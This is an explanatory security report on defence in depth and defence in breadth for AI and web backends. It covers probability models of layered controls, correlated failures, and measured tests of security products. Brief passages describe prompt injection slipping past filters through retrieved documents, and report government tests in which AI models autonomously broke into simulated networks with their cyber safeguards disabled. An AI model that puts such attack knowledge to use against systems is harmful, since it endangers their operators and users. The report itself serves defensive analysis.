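# Defence in depth and defence in breadth for AI and web backends

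## What do defence in depth and defence in breadth mean for a backend?

Defence in depth and defence in breadth are two principles of computer security. A system has depth when an intruder who takes a given route in must defeat several different controls, one after another. It has breadth when every route in has some control on it, including those through suppliers, software updates and discarded equipment. Both apply to the backend of an AI service, which is the set of servers that store data and process requests behind the website or app.

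Most of an AI backend is an ordinary web backend with logins, databases and passwords, and ordinary break-ins work on it. It also holds the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. It runs on costly GPUs, the processors that do the model's arithmetic, and the model acts on text that strangers wrote. A system's attack surface is everything in it that an attacker can try to exploit. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) gives an assistant that reads documents and uses tools on a user's behalf as its example of an expanded attack surface.

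### The example service

For example, a seller of office supplies might run a chat service for its customers, and a customer might ask it how much they spent on paper last year.

The request first reaches the gateway, the internet-facing server. The gateway checks the customer's credentials, rejects requests from anyone who sends too many, and passes the rest to the application server, which runs the company's own code. The application server fetches the customer's orders and earlier conversations from the customer database. It combines the company's standing instructions, the fetched records and the new question into a prompt, and sends it to the inference engine. This software, such as the widely used vLLM, loads a model onto GPUs and computes its output. The engine read the weights from the weights store when it started and has kept a copy in the memory of the GPU hosts since.

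The service gives the model tools so that it can calculate the total instead of guessing. The model first writes a short program that adds up the orders. The application server passes the program to the tool runner, a machine that runs code and fetches web pages for the model. The application server then sends the result back to the inference engine for a second pass. The answer returns through the gateway, and the application server saves a copy in the database.

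The control plane is the systems that deploy and configure the other components and hold credentials for them. It was not involved in any of this, but it had earlier started each of these machines and given them their passwords and keys. It can also replace the code on any of them.

| Component | What it holds | What an intruder could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Customers' credentials as they arrive; encryption keys | Impersonate customers, or take the whole service offline |
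| Application server | The company's code and instructions; a database password | Run any query that the password allows |
| Customer database | Accounts, orders, conversations | Sell the data, alter it or hold it to ransom |
| Tool runner | Little data; computing power and a network connection | Probe the neighbouring machines |
| Inference engine and GPU hosts | A working copy of the weights; every prompt that passes through | Copy the model, read conversations, change answers, use the GPUs |
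| Weights store | The master copy of the weights | Copy the model, or put an altered one in its place |
| Control plane | Credentials for all the other components | All of the above |

The most exposed parts of this backend are not the most valuable. The tool runner holds almost nothing worth stealing, yet it runs code that nobody at the company has read. No customer ever connects to the weights store, which holds the most valuable file.

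### From one machine to the next

An attacker has compromised a component when they can run their own code on it or give it commands using credentials it accepts. Attackers rarely stop at one component. For example, an attacker who uses a flaw in the application server to run commands there might find the database password in the server's settings and log in to the database. Moving from the first compromised machine or account to others is called lateral movement. A component's blast radius is everything an attacker can read, change or stop after compromising it.

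The damage an intruder can do depends heavily on permissions. If the password belongs to an administrator's account, the intruder can read and delete every table. The chat feature only needs to read orders and add to conversations, and an account with only those rights would keep payroll records and staff passwords out of the intruder's reach. Under the principle of least privilege, every program and person gets only the permissions the job requires. This doesn't remove the flaw in the application server, but it limits what an intruder can gain by exploiting it.

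Designers apply the same idea to whole machines by dividing a system into compartments, each with its own permissions and limited connections to the rest. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defines "complete isolation" as dividing a system into compartments so that neither information nor control can flow between them. No working backend meets that standard, because a gateway has to pass requests on, but a designer can keep the connections few and narrow. The tutorial's glossary defines "confinement" as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. This is the tool runner's particular difficulty, because a program that a model has just written is borrowed in this sense.

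Isolation keeps code in one compartment from reading or changing another. Two common forms are containers and virtual machines, and both involve the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. A container is a program, or a group of programs, to which the kernel gives a private view of files, network and other programs. All the containers on a host share its kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let an intruder out of one container and into the rest. A virtual machine imitates an entire computer and runs its own kernel, while separate software, the hypervisor, divides the real hardware among the virtual machines. An intruder who takes over the kernel inside a virtual machine must still get past the hypervisor. Virtual machines generally use more memory and start more slowly than containers, and how much stronger their boundary is depends on the set-up,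 particularly where GPUs are involved.

### Defence in depth

Defence in depth was originally a military strategy. An army holds several lines, one behind another, so that the attacker's supplies run thin on the way through them, and then counter-attacks. Small (2011), in *Defense in Depth*, argues that the analogy fails for computers because attackers are as effective from far away as from nearby, and because a company cannot lawfully strike back, so the attacker never goes away. Both points are correct, but they apply more to the name than to the practice. Delaying an attacker is still useful if somebody is watching the network, because every further step gives the defenders another chance to notice the intruder and shut off access.

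Official definitions of defence in depth call for several layers but have little else in common. *Defence-in-Depth*, a page by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, collects these definitions. In the International Atomic Energy Agency's version, adversaries must overcome or circumvent each layer to reach their goal. The industrial standard ISA-62443 calls for several security measures, preferably in layers, that delay an attack if they do not prevent it. The US standards institute NIST has a much broader definition: a strategy that combines people, technology and operations to set up barriers across an organisation's "layers and missions". Under the atomic agency's definition, a control counts only if it stands in the adversary's way, whereas under NIST's, a staff training course and a firewall on an unrelated network could both count towards the depth of the same system.

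Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, also find that practitioners use the term "defence in depth" loosely. Some group their controls as physical, technical or administrative. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has used eight categories, including compliance, identity and incident management. Others order their controls from the perimeter inwards, through the network, the individual machine and the application to the data. Only this arrangement shows which controls an intruder would meet one after another.

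Recent writing on AI agents (models that act through tools) has the same problem. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) describes defence in depth as mechanisms that work at different stages and against different attack vectors, such as one filter on the model's input and another on its output. Those two filters are on the same route, since a malicious request has to get past both. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a minimal stack for defence in depth that includes a safety-trained model, controls on the agent's memory, signed messages between agents, and human review of irreversible actions. Signed messages don't stop an attacker who plants instructions in a web page that the agent reads, so a good part of this stack is defence in breadth, although the paper calls it defence in depth.

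From here on, defence in depth has the narrow meaning of placing several different controls, called layers, on the same route so that an intruder must defeat all of them.

Ee and colleagues take three requirements for defence in depth from nuclear reactor safety, where the idea is most fully worked out: layers should be independent, so that one event cannot overcome several of them; they should be diverse in design; and there should be backups. They recount an accident that shows why counting layers alone can mislead. In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of the two nuclear bombs that fell from it began its detonation process. Of the bomb's four safety mechanisms, the fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, and the last, a low-voltage switch, prevented the explosion.

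A reactor benefits from a second, identical pump because pumps wear out at different times. Duplicating a filter in a backend adds little protection against an attacker, because a message that gets past the first filter will also get past its copy. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* represents a defence by the set of attacks against which it is effective. By that measure, two controls that stop exactly the same attacks amount to one layer against a deliberate attacker.

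### Three meanings of defence in breadth

"Defence in breadth" is less common and even less settled. An official US government definition, in NIST's online glossary, describes it as a planned set of activities to reduce the risk of exploitable vulnerabilities at every stage of a system's life, from design and development through manufacturing, packaging, assembly, system integration, distribution, operations and maintenance to retirement. NIST took the wording from the glossary of the US Committee on National Security Systems and repeats it in its guidance on supply chains, where it fits best. For the chat service, it would cover where the model file came from, the open-source libraries inside the inference engine, and the old disks that still hold a copy of the weights when the company sells its servers.

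Attackers can also get in through these stages. In the SolarWinds attack, which Ee and colleagues cite, intruders with links to Russia used a software supplier's update process to get around standard defences and infect 18,000 companies. Such an intruder does not need to attack the gateway, because the customer installs the malicious code during routine maintenance.

Lance Cleghorn's *Network Defense Methodology* (2013), which compares the two principles, uses "defence in breadth" quite differently. There the term means putting several different products at the common points of attack, such as two makers' firewalls, one behind the other. Small had used the name for much the same thing in 2011, recommending overlapping technologies so that one product catches what another misses. But most people call this defence in depth. Two firewalls in a row fit the Hong Kong government's definition of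 defence in depth, also in Fraunhofer's collection, which is the use of several layers to guard against the failure of a single component.

Cleghorn objects that this kind of breadth is expensive to run and draws attention away from other areas. Each product needs updates, configuration and somebody to read its alerts, which leaves less time for everything else. The network-equipment company F5 makes a similar complaint about depth in a post entitled *Goodbye Defense in Depth. Hello Defense in Breadth.* When several devices each open and inspect the same traffic, the network slows down, and some security staff respond by switching functions off. F5 recommends a single platform for the entire network stack, an approach it calls breadth, and it sells such a platform. Small also complains that layered defences are massive, costly and hard to manage. All three objections are therefore to the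 overhead of stacking products, whether the stack is called depth or breadth.

The objection is strong when the controls are near-duplicates and weaker when they work in different ways. Three antivirus programs on one laptop are about three times the trouble of one and are likely to miss many of the same files. F5's *Build Defense in Depth with Dissimilar Protections* contrasts three such programs with a network filter, a list of permitted software and a scanner for email attachments, and reserves the term "true defense in depth" for the mixed set. Some dissimilar controls also need little upkeep and no new product, such as a rule that lets the GPU hosts accept connections only from the application server. Other areas get neglected because the budget is limited and nobody has listed them, which can also happen at a company with a single firewall. F5's single platform cuts the overhead, but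 one flaw in the platform may let an attacker past every control on it.

Other writers use "breadth" to mean coverage of entry routes, the sequences of steps by which an intruder can reach something valuable from outside. In an example from ITPro Today's *Core Concepts*, a company checks for viruses at several separate points, but any one infected file goes through at most one of those checks, which the article calls "breadth but no depth". Kewley and Lowry, whom Small quotes, define breadth as "multiple mechanisms across multiple attack classes", and conclude from an experiment that depth without breadth can be ineffective against a sophisticated adversary. Ray Parks, who took part in attacks on layered defences for a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, wrote that "Depth without Breadth is useless" in a message that Newstrom (2002) quotes on a security mailing list.

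From here on, defence in breadth means covering every entry route and every stage of a system's life, including its suppliers, so that none is left weakly guarded. This definition combines the meaning based on entry routes with NIST's, because the SolarWinds attack suggests the two belong together. This report treats what Cleghorn called breadth as part of defence in depth.

Breadth in this sense is hard to achieve, partly because defenders work on the attacks they know. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* sorts published defences into a grid of 28 cells, by the layer of the agent they protect and the timing of the attack. The defences cluster around well-studied attacks, and seven cells have none. A company that copied the published defences would have the same gaps, though an empty cell doesn't prove that anyone is attacking there.

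### One budget for both

The US National Security Agency's paper *Defense in Depth* recommends balancing protection against cost, performance and operational needs, which requires trade-offs. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, describes depth as spreading resources over several independent layers instead of building one that seems very secure, and is suspicious that people only ever speak well of it. Money spent on a fourth layer could have gone into strengthening the first, or into protecting a route that has no layers.

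Suppose the company running the chat service can afford four controls to protect the weights. For simplicity, assume that each control stops nine attempts in ten and that the controls fail independently, though real ones often don't. The company knows of two routes to the weights. One leads through the gateway and the application server to the GPU hosts, and the other leads from an engineer's stolen laptop through the control plane to the weights store. With all four controls on the gateway route, one attempt in 10,000 succeeds there, but every attempt through the laptop succeeds, so a competent intruder will use the laptop. With two controls on each route, one attempt in 100 succeeds on either.

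Then an audit finds two more routes: a software library that an attacker could tamper with at the supplier, and a backup of the weights in a forgotten storage account. The company can now put one control on each of the four routes. This leaves no route open, but one attempt in ten succeeds on each, and a single flaw in a control is enough to let an attacker through. Getting back to one in 100 on every route would take eight controls. The number of controls is roughly the number of routes times the number of layers, so each principle increases the number of controls the other needs, and neither is worth much alone.

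*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (2009) models defence mathematically, with a defender dividing a fixed budget over an attack graph, a map of the steps open to an attacker. One example is a simplified data centre with a web server in front of a database. The web server has the larger attack surface because it exposes a complete application, while the database exposes only a simple query interface. But if the defender spends the whole budget on the web server, the attacker goes for the database, so the best defence for this network is in depth. In the same model, the best defence for some other systems is a guarded perimeter.

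Multiplying the number of routes by the number of layers gives the most controls a backend could need. The actual number can be lower, because one control can sometimes cover several routes. ITPro Today illustrates this with a castle, whose defenders have a longer circle to hold the farther out they build. A cap on how much data may leave the company's network is like a wall close to the keep, because it hinders anyone who tries to take the weights out, whether they came in through the gateway, the laptop or the library. It doesn't protect the backup in the forgotten storage account, which is outside that network and needs its own control.

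## How much protection should another layer add in theory?

The example of four controls around the weights considered one attempt at a time and assumed that the controls fail independently. A real service faces many attempts, and its controls often share weaknesses. *Defense in Depth: The Basics of Blockade and Delay* (Andrew Lohn, 2019) gives simple models that allow for both, and distinguishes two ways of using layers. In a blockade, at least one layer has to stop each attacker. In a delay strategy, every layer may eventually fail, and the layers only have to give somebody enough time to notice and remove the intruder.

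### Layers as a blockade

Suppose a route has n layers, and each fails to stop an attempt with probability p. An attempt succeeds only if every layer fails. If the layers fail independently, this happens with probability p^n, so the layers stop the attempt with probability 1 − p^n. If attackers make N independent attempts, the layers stop all of them with probability (1 − p^n)^N. The chance of at least one breach is therefore:

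1 − (1 − p^n)^N

The table gives the results for 100 attempts against layers that each miss one attempt in five (p = 0.2).

| Layers | Chance that a single attempt succeeds | Chance of a breach in 100 attempts | The same, if failures are linked (f = 2, explained below) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 4% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 55% | 96% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 15% | 72% |
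| 5 | 0.032% | 3% | 40% |
| 6 | 0.0064% | 0.6% | 19% |

The benefit of one more layer depends on how many there are already. Each independent layer cuts a single attempt's chance of success to a fifth of what it was. Over 100 attempts, though, the second layer barely lowers the chance that at least one succeeds, so a company that judged the whole approach by that layer would give up too early. The third and fourth layers account for most of the reduction, and the sixth lowers the chance by less than three percentage points.

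A blockade works well against more attempts but poorly against better ones. If each layer misses 20% of attempts (p = 0.2), each extra layer offsets about a fivefold increase in attempts, so ten layers would keep the chance of a breach near 10% even against a million attempts. If each layer misses 40%, four layers give a 93% chance of a breach in 100 attempts, and it takes seven to get back to 15%. If each misses 80%, it takes 29. No number of layers is enough against a technique that beats every layer every time.

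The company could also spend its money on making the existing layers harder to beat. Lohn assumes that halving a layer's failure rate roughly doubles its price. On that assumption, four layers that each fail 20% of the time cost 20 units in total. The same protection costs 50 units with two layers that each fail 4% of the time, and about 17.5 units with six that each fail 34% of the time. Lohn's example also favours a modest number of medium-strength layers. But the price curve is a guess, and it leaves out the staff time that each extra product takes, which is a reason to use fewer, stronger layers.

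### When layers fail together

Lohn accounts for shared weaknesses with a dependence factor, f, which multiplies the failure probability of every layer after the first. Once the first layer has failed, each later layer fails with probability fp instead of p, so the chance that one attempt succeeds becomes f^(n−1) × p^n. With f = 2 and p = 0.2, each later layer fails with probability 40%, and the chance of a breach in 100 attempts rises from 55% to 96% for three layers and from 15% to 72% for four. Even six dependent layers do slightly worse than four independent ones. At f = 5, every later layer fails whenever the first does, as with the duplicated filter.

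Layers can be linked in this way without sharing any component. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) considers two intrusion detectors that fail independently on any particular attack. Some attacks are harder to spot than others, often for both detectors. The chance that both miss the next attack is the product of their average miss rates plus the covariance, which measures how far they tend to miss the same attacks.

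For example, suppose that half of all attempts are clumsy and never get past any layer, while the other half are skilled and have a 40% chance of getting past each layer. The average failure rate of a layer is then 20%. Of the skilled attempts, 16% get past two layers. That is 8% of all attempts, compared with 4% if the layers failed independently, so the dependence factor is 2. This calculation assumes that attackers don't know which of their attempts are clumsy. If they make only skilled attempts, 100 of them have a 93% chance of at least one breach through four layers, compared with 72% for 100 attempts of both kinds.

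The covariance can also be negative, in which case two layers can do better together than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini recommend choosing each layer to be strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others, so the two best detectors on the market may not be the best pair. To judge how much two real products overlap, a buyer needs each one's measured miss rate by type of attack, but Littlewood and Strigini complain that published tests often give only an average.

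The average can mislead badly for an AI service. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives an example with illustrative figures. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. When a user types such text directly, the model refuses 60% of the time, an input filter catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%, so 6% of attempts get past all three. When the text is hidden in a document that the service retrieves, 42% get past all three, and the input filter hardly helps because it never sees the document. A request for a document that the user has no right to read gets past all three every time, and only access control on the document stops it.

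Sometimes the link between layers is a single shared part. In the chat service, the gateway and the control plane might both rely on the same login system, so that one flaw in it opens both. This is a common-cause failure. Sakharov (2026), in *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, a study of protection systems at the CERN particle accelerator, gives a formula for two barriers:

chance that both fail = c + (1 − c) × p₁ × p₂

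Here c is the probability of the shared failure, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each layer fails for its own reasons. If two layers each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail 0.01% of the time. A shared failure with a probability of 0.1% raises this to about 0.11%, eleven times as much.

A third layer that depends on the same login system would lower the figure to about 0.10%, whereas halving the shared failure would lower it to 0.06%. A common cause sets a floor that no number of layers can get below, so the useful step is to find and remove the shared part. Under Lohn's dependence factor, by contrast, extra layers keep helping as long as fp is below 1. Sakharov warns that different technologies don't guarantee independence, because two different sensors may still trigger the same final switch.

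### Layers that buy time

In the delay model, an attacker breaks one layer after another while the defender looks for broken layers and repairs them. Each broken layer is another piece of evidence for the defender to find, so repairs speed up as the damage grows. Lohn expresses this as a rate of change:

new broken layers per day = 1 ÷ (days to find and break a layer) − (layers now broken) ÷ (days to discover and repair one)

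The number of broken layers climbs at first and then levels off where the two terms are equal. If the company has more layers than that, the intruder never gets through all of them. The condition for a successful defence is:

n > time to discover ÷ time to break

The time to break a layer includes finding it, and the time to discover a break includes repairing it. If an intruder needs two days to break each layer and the company needs ten days to discover and repair each break, the number of broken layers levels off at five. Six layers are therefore enough, even though each one can be broken and the company is five times slower than the intruder.

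This version assumes that broken layers stay visible. If intruders cover their tracks, the defender can detect only their work on the current layer. Lohn gives their chance of passing n layers undetected as e^(−λτn), where λ is the rate at which the defender detects an active attack and τ is the time spent on each layer. Suppose discovery takes up nearly all of the ten days in the example. A careful intruder then gets through the six layers that were enough before about 30% of the time, and reducing that to 5% takes 15 layers. The three quantities in the exponent are multiplied, so detecting intruders twice as fast has the same effect as doubling the number of layers.

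When there are several attackers, the number of layers needed depends on whether they benefit from each other's work. If a layer that one attacker breaks is then open to all, the number grows in proportion to the number of attackers, and ten attackers in the example would require more than 50 layers. Lohn calls this playing "whack-a-mole" and considers it untenable for organisations with many enemies. If each attacker has to break every layer separately, the number grows far more slowly, as in the blockade.

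### Attackers that learn

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) combines blockade and delay to model a persistent attacker who remembers what worked. Each attempt breaks the current layer with probability p, and a broken layer stays open to that attacker. On average, (1 − p) ÷ p attempts fail before one succeeds. Each failed attempt goes unnoticed with probability u. If the defender notices one, the defender shuts the attacker out and repairs every layer. Lohn calculates the chance of getting through n layers unnoticed as u raised to the power n(1 − p) ÷ p.

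Lohn's example has 100,000 attackers facing 15 defences. Each defence takes 20 attempts to break on average (p = 0.05), and the defender notices 5% of attempts. The formula gives a single attacker about a one in 2.2 million chance of success, and the chance that any of the 100,000 succeeds is under 5%.

This is too optimistic, because the formula treats every attacker as having average luck. Some attackers break a layer on the first or second try, and they are the ones who get through unnoticed. Each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking the layer and a 4.75% chance of failing and being noticed. Otherwise, the attacker fails unnoticed and tries again. The chance of breaking the layer before being noticed is therefore 5 ÷ 9.75, or about 51%. The chance of breaking all 15 layers unnoticed is about one in 22,000, so with 100,000 attackers a breach is about 99% likely. Getting the chance of a breach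 under 5% takes 22 layers.

Lohn's broader conclusion still holds after the correction. Each layer still roughly halves an attacker's chance of success, so a defender facing twice as many attackers needs about one more layer. Better detection also still makes a large difference. With the original 15 layers, noticing 10% of attempts instead of 5% cuts the chance of a breach from about 99% to about 1%.

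### Do the assumptions hold?

The first assumption is that attempts are independent. Lohn points out that the attempts in a mass attack by a worm or botnet (a network of hijacked computers) usually all fail or all succeed against a given target, because they are identical. A hundred such attempts count as one, so the chance of breaching four independent layers would be 0.16% instead of 15%.

AI agents vary more than worms do. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tests on two simulated networks with no active defences. One version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed an attack on the first in six of ten attempts and on the second in three of ten. At a success rate of three in ten, ten independent attempts would have a 97% chance of at least one success. Using several different models may add less variety than it seems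 to. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research finding that different models' errors became more correlated as the models became more capable. This correlation would reduce an attacker's effective number of independent attempts, but it would also raise the dependence factor for a company that uses similar models to write and check its software.

The second assumption is that somebody is likely to notice. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the incident-response firm Mandiant's cases from 2025. The median intruder had been inside for 14 days before discovery, and in nearly half of the cases someone other than the victim detected the intrusion first. The security firm CrowdStrike (2026) found that criminal intruders took 29 minutes on average to begin lateral movement, and 27 seconds in the fastest case.

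If each such move broke one layer, the delay condition would require about 700 layers. This isn't an estimate for any particular company, because the two firms studied different incidents and Mandiant mostly sees cases in which the defences have already failed. But the gap is far too wide for extra layers to close. A company with five layers that each last 29 minutes has less than two and a half hours to discover the intruder and repair the damage.

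Adding more detectors also produces more false alarms. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models a system that raises an alarm whenever any one of its detectors does. If each detector catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless events, going from three detectors to four raises the share of attacks caught from 99.2% to 99.8%, and the share of harmless events flagged from about 3% to 4%. A busy service has far more harmless events than attacks, and its analysts can read only a limited number of alerts. An alert about a real attack may therefore wait longer in the queue, which lengthens the time to discover the attack.

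Some attacks are over before anyone can respond. Sakharov notes that a barrier is useless if it acts after the damage is irreversible. When no active response can be quick enough, the accelerator relies on passive protection, such as blocks of material that absorb a stray beam. In the chat service, withholding a database permission from the application server is also passive protection, since it limits an intruder whether or not anyone is watching.

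The third assumption is that discovery leads to a full repair. Lohn supposes that the defender's logs reveal every broken layer. Kutscher describes Brickstorm, a backdoor that intruders install on network equipment and that routinely survives reboots and standard clean-ups. Intruders using it have stayed for nearly 400 days, while many companies delete their logs after 90, so the record of how the intruders got in is gone. Some flaws also have no patch yet. Mandiant estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting a vulnerability, on average, seven days before its patch came out.

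Lohn's learning model loses its protection if the defender makes no repairs. An attacker who comes back after each removal and resumes at the same layer gets through all 15 layers in about 300 attempts, even though the defender notices about 14 of them. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* shows that when the number of possible attacks is finite, repair after discovery eventually closes all of them if every open attack keeps some chance of discovery, the repairs work, and later updates don't undo them. A backend whose inference engine and libraries change every few weeks can easily break the last condition. New software also brings new flaws, and the paper shows that when the attack surface keeps growing, the defender may eventually close each attack but never have all of them closed at once.

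Lohn also assumes that attackers don't tell each other which layers are open, since defenders might be listening. But criminals do share access to victims. According to Kutscher, groups that specialise in breaking in now pass a victim on to a second group after a median of 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022. This is a private deal between two groups, so it doesn't amount to the whack-a-mole case. A single operator running thousands of AI agents could come much closer to it, because the agents could share every discovery without telling anyone else. Lohn's model also errs in the other direction, because it doesn't include the fact that a patch prompted by one attacker stops others relying on the same flaw.

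### Faster and more varied attacks

AI makes attempts cheaper. In an AISI test on a real cloud platform, a model searched for ways to reach other users' data and found an attack that chained five independent steps. The model usage cost less than £150, and at that price £15,000 would pay for 100 such searches. In the blockade model, this is the easier kind of change to absorb, because a few more independent layers make up for a large increase in attempts.

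The effect of speed depends on whether only attackers get faster or defenders do too. If both become a million times faster, each attempt has the same chance of success, but attackers can make a million times as many. When detecting an attack takes as long as breaking a layer, Lohn's 2025 formulas imply that about 14 extra layers would offset the additional attempts. If only attackers speed up, the number of layers has to grow in proportion to their speed. If an intruder needed five hours per layer instead of two days, the company in the earlier example would need about 50 layers instead of six.

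Lohn doubts that attackers will gain so much. Phishing depends on how quickly people respond, and network speed limits how fast files can be stolen. Attackers often go slowly to avoid setting off alerts, and defenders can slow them further with account lock-outs, transfer limits and human approval for risky actions. In the learning model, speed alone helps an attacker little, because each failed attempt carries the same risk of discovery however fast it is. The attacker benefits more from needing fewer attempts or making ones that are harder to detect.

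Attackers' skill matters more than their speed or numbers in all of these models, and it is rising quickly. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a simulated network with stronger security controls than the institute's earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. With their safeguards against cyber misuse switched off, the two OpenAI models broke through in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt, and more attempts might have achieved little. A company that chooses its number of layers from a measured failure rate therefore has to measure again when a more capable model comes out.

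## Do real layers fail independently?

Real layers usually share some weaknesses, and the number they share depends largely on whether they examine the same evidence. When two AI models checked the same proposed actions, both missed the same dangerous action four to five times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. A model paired with a list of fixed rules came close to the rate expected for independent failures. But most of the experiments didn't include an attacker who adapted to the defences.

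### Programs written separately

The best-known test comes from software reliability. In N-version programming, several people each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority answer. This works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They told the students not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

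Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, and on two of those inputs eight did. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such inputs. The excess was much larger for some pairs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of those and 613 more. If those two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

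Some of the shared faults came from misunderstanding the mathematics. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't always true when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults involved at least two programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people make mistakes in the same places even when they work separately.

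Most of the students had little professional experience, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. But the most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the shared mistakes. Proponents of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses them of describing it inaccurately. The original paper concluded that several versions together may be less reliable than they would be if they failed independently, but it did not call the method useless.

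Testing with random inputs also understates the problem for a backend, because an attacker who finds an input that makes two programs fail together can send it repeatedly. The question is practical again because language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper to write, as *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. The company running the chat service could have a model write three versions of the gateway's request filter, but it would then be relying on one model to misunderstand the task in three different ways. The students were 27 different people and, unlike some inference engines, their programs shared no code, yet they still made the same mistakes.

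### Security products against live attacks

Littlewood and Strigini complained that published tests of security products often give only an average miss rate. In *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*, Boggs, Du and Stolfo (2014) recorded which attacks each product caught. A drive-by download infects a computer when its user opens a malicious web page. For five and a half weeks, they took links from a live feed of about a million spam emails a day and opened them in deliberately vulnerable virtual machines. They kept the email, web addresses, network traffic and downloaded file from each infection, so they could run the same attacks against more than 40 products, including antivirus engines, an email filter, a network monitor and four blacklists of malicious domains. They grouped the attacks into 36 clusters with similar emails, and counted a product as detecting a cluster only if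 it detected every attack in the cluster.

The average product caught 11.3 of the 36 clusters on its first scan. The best antivirus product caught 29, the best domain blacklist caught 22, and together they caught 33. If they failed independently, both would miss 7/36 × 14/36 of the clusters, or 2.7 of the 36, and together they would catch the other 33.3.

This result is close to independence, but it covers only one pair of products and 36 clusters. The pair's dependence factor is about 1.1. It would have been about 1.5 if one more cluster had got past both products, or 0.7 if one fewer had. Both products' detection rates are probably inflated too, because they were the best of their kind on these particular attacks.

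Across all the pairs, the products overlapped slightly more than chance on average, and some pairs overlapped less. Even a slight overlap can matter. Boggs and colleagues give the example of two products that catch 90% and 80% of attacks, with a correlation of 0.2 between their results, and put the combined detection rate at slightly less than 98%. The usual formula gives a lower figure:

chance that both miss = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

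Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and r is the correlation. The first term is the 2% that independence predicts, and the correlation adds 2.4%. The pair therefore catches 95.6% of attacks and misses 4.4%, more than twice the rate that independence predicts. When the products are better, the same correlation increases the combined miss rate by a larger proportion, because the first term shrinks faster than the second.

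How independent two products look may also depend on when they are tested. Boggs and colleagues kept rescanning the attacks, and over the following weeks the average number of clusters a product detected rose from 11.3 to 27.3. When a product eventually detected something it had missed, the delay averaged 5.7 days. Some of the difference between two products on the first day may therefore arise because one vendor heard of the attack before the other. A second product still helps in that case, because the company only has to wait for the quicker vendor.

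*Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), an older study of antivirus engines, used many more samples. It tested 32 engines on 1,599 malicious files, resubmitting each file daily for up to 30 days, and dropped the six worst engines from the comparison. None of the remaining 26 had a perfect record, but 80 of the 325 possible pairs did, as did 87% of the sets of five.

These gains are large, but smaller than independent failures would produce. In 131 of the pairs, both engines missed the same file in at least one check in 1,000. Every engine missed fewer than 10% of checks by itself, so an independent pair could reach that joint rate only if each engine missed more than 1%. Only ten engines missed that many, and they form just 45 pairs, so independence could explain at most 45 of the 131. Both product tests are more than a decade old, so their figures are no guide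 to what a company should buy now.

### Different evidence or a better sensor?

In the drive-by test, three clusters got past both the best antivirus product and the best domain blacklist. For a company that already has both, a third product helps mainly by catching any of those three. The network monitor Snort caught two of them, although its total of 27 clusters was lower than the antivirus product's. The email filter SpamAssassin caught all three.

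The email filter had an advantage because every attack in the test had arrived as mass spam. Boggs and colleagues expect email filters and domain blacklists to start failing against attackers who email chosen victims and use new domains. The product that best catches what other layers miss from one kind of attacker may therefore do little against another.

People's mistakes were almost unrelated to the products' mistakes. The researchers sent harmless versions of the emails to 360 users, and 17 clicked on the link. On average, 14 products detected each email cluster that had fooled someone, compared with 15 for all clusters. There were few clicks, but there is no sign in these results that the emails that fool people are much harder for software to detect.

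Another test is closer to the chat service. Boggs, Zhao and colleagues, in *Synthetic Data Generation and Defense in Depth Measurement of Web Applications*, set up three web applications, simulated ordinary users, and launched attacks that broke in and copied data. They ran 19 sensors on four kinds of record, which they call layers: six sensors on web requests, six on database queries, six on the calls programs make to the operating system, and one on file accesses.

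The attacks on one of the applications, the blogging software WordPress, used two exploits. One left no trace in the database records that the sensors examined, so no database sensor could detect more than 50% of the attacks. Combining all six database sensors would not have raised that limit, even though they used several different methods. The attacks on another application, TestLink, all left traces in the database, and five of the six sensors scored at least 0.97 out of 1 on a measure that combines detections and false alarms.

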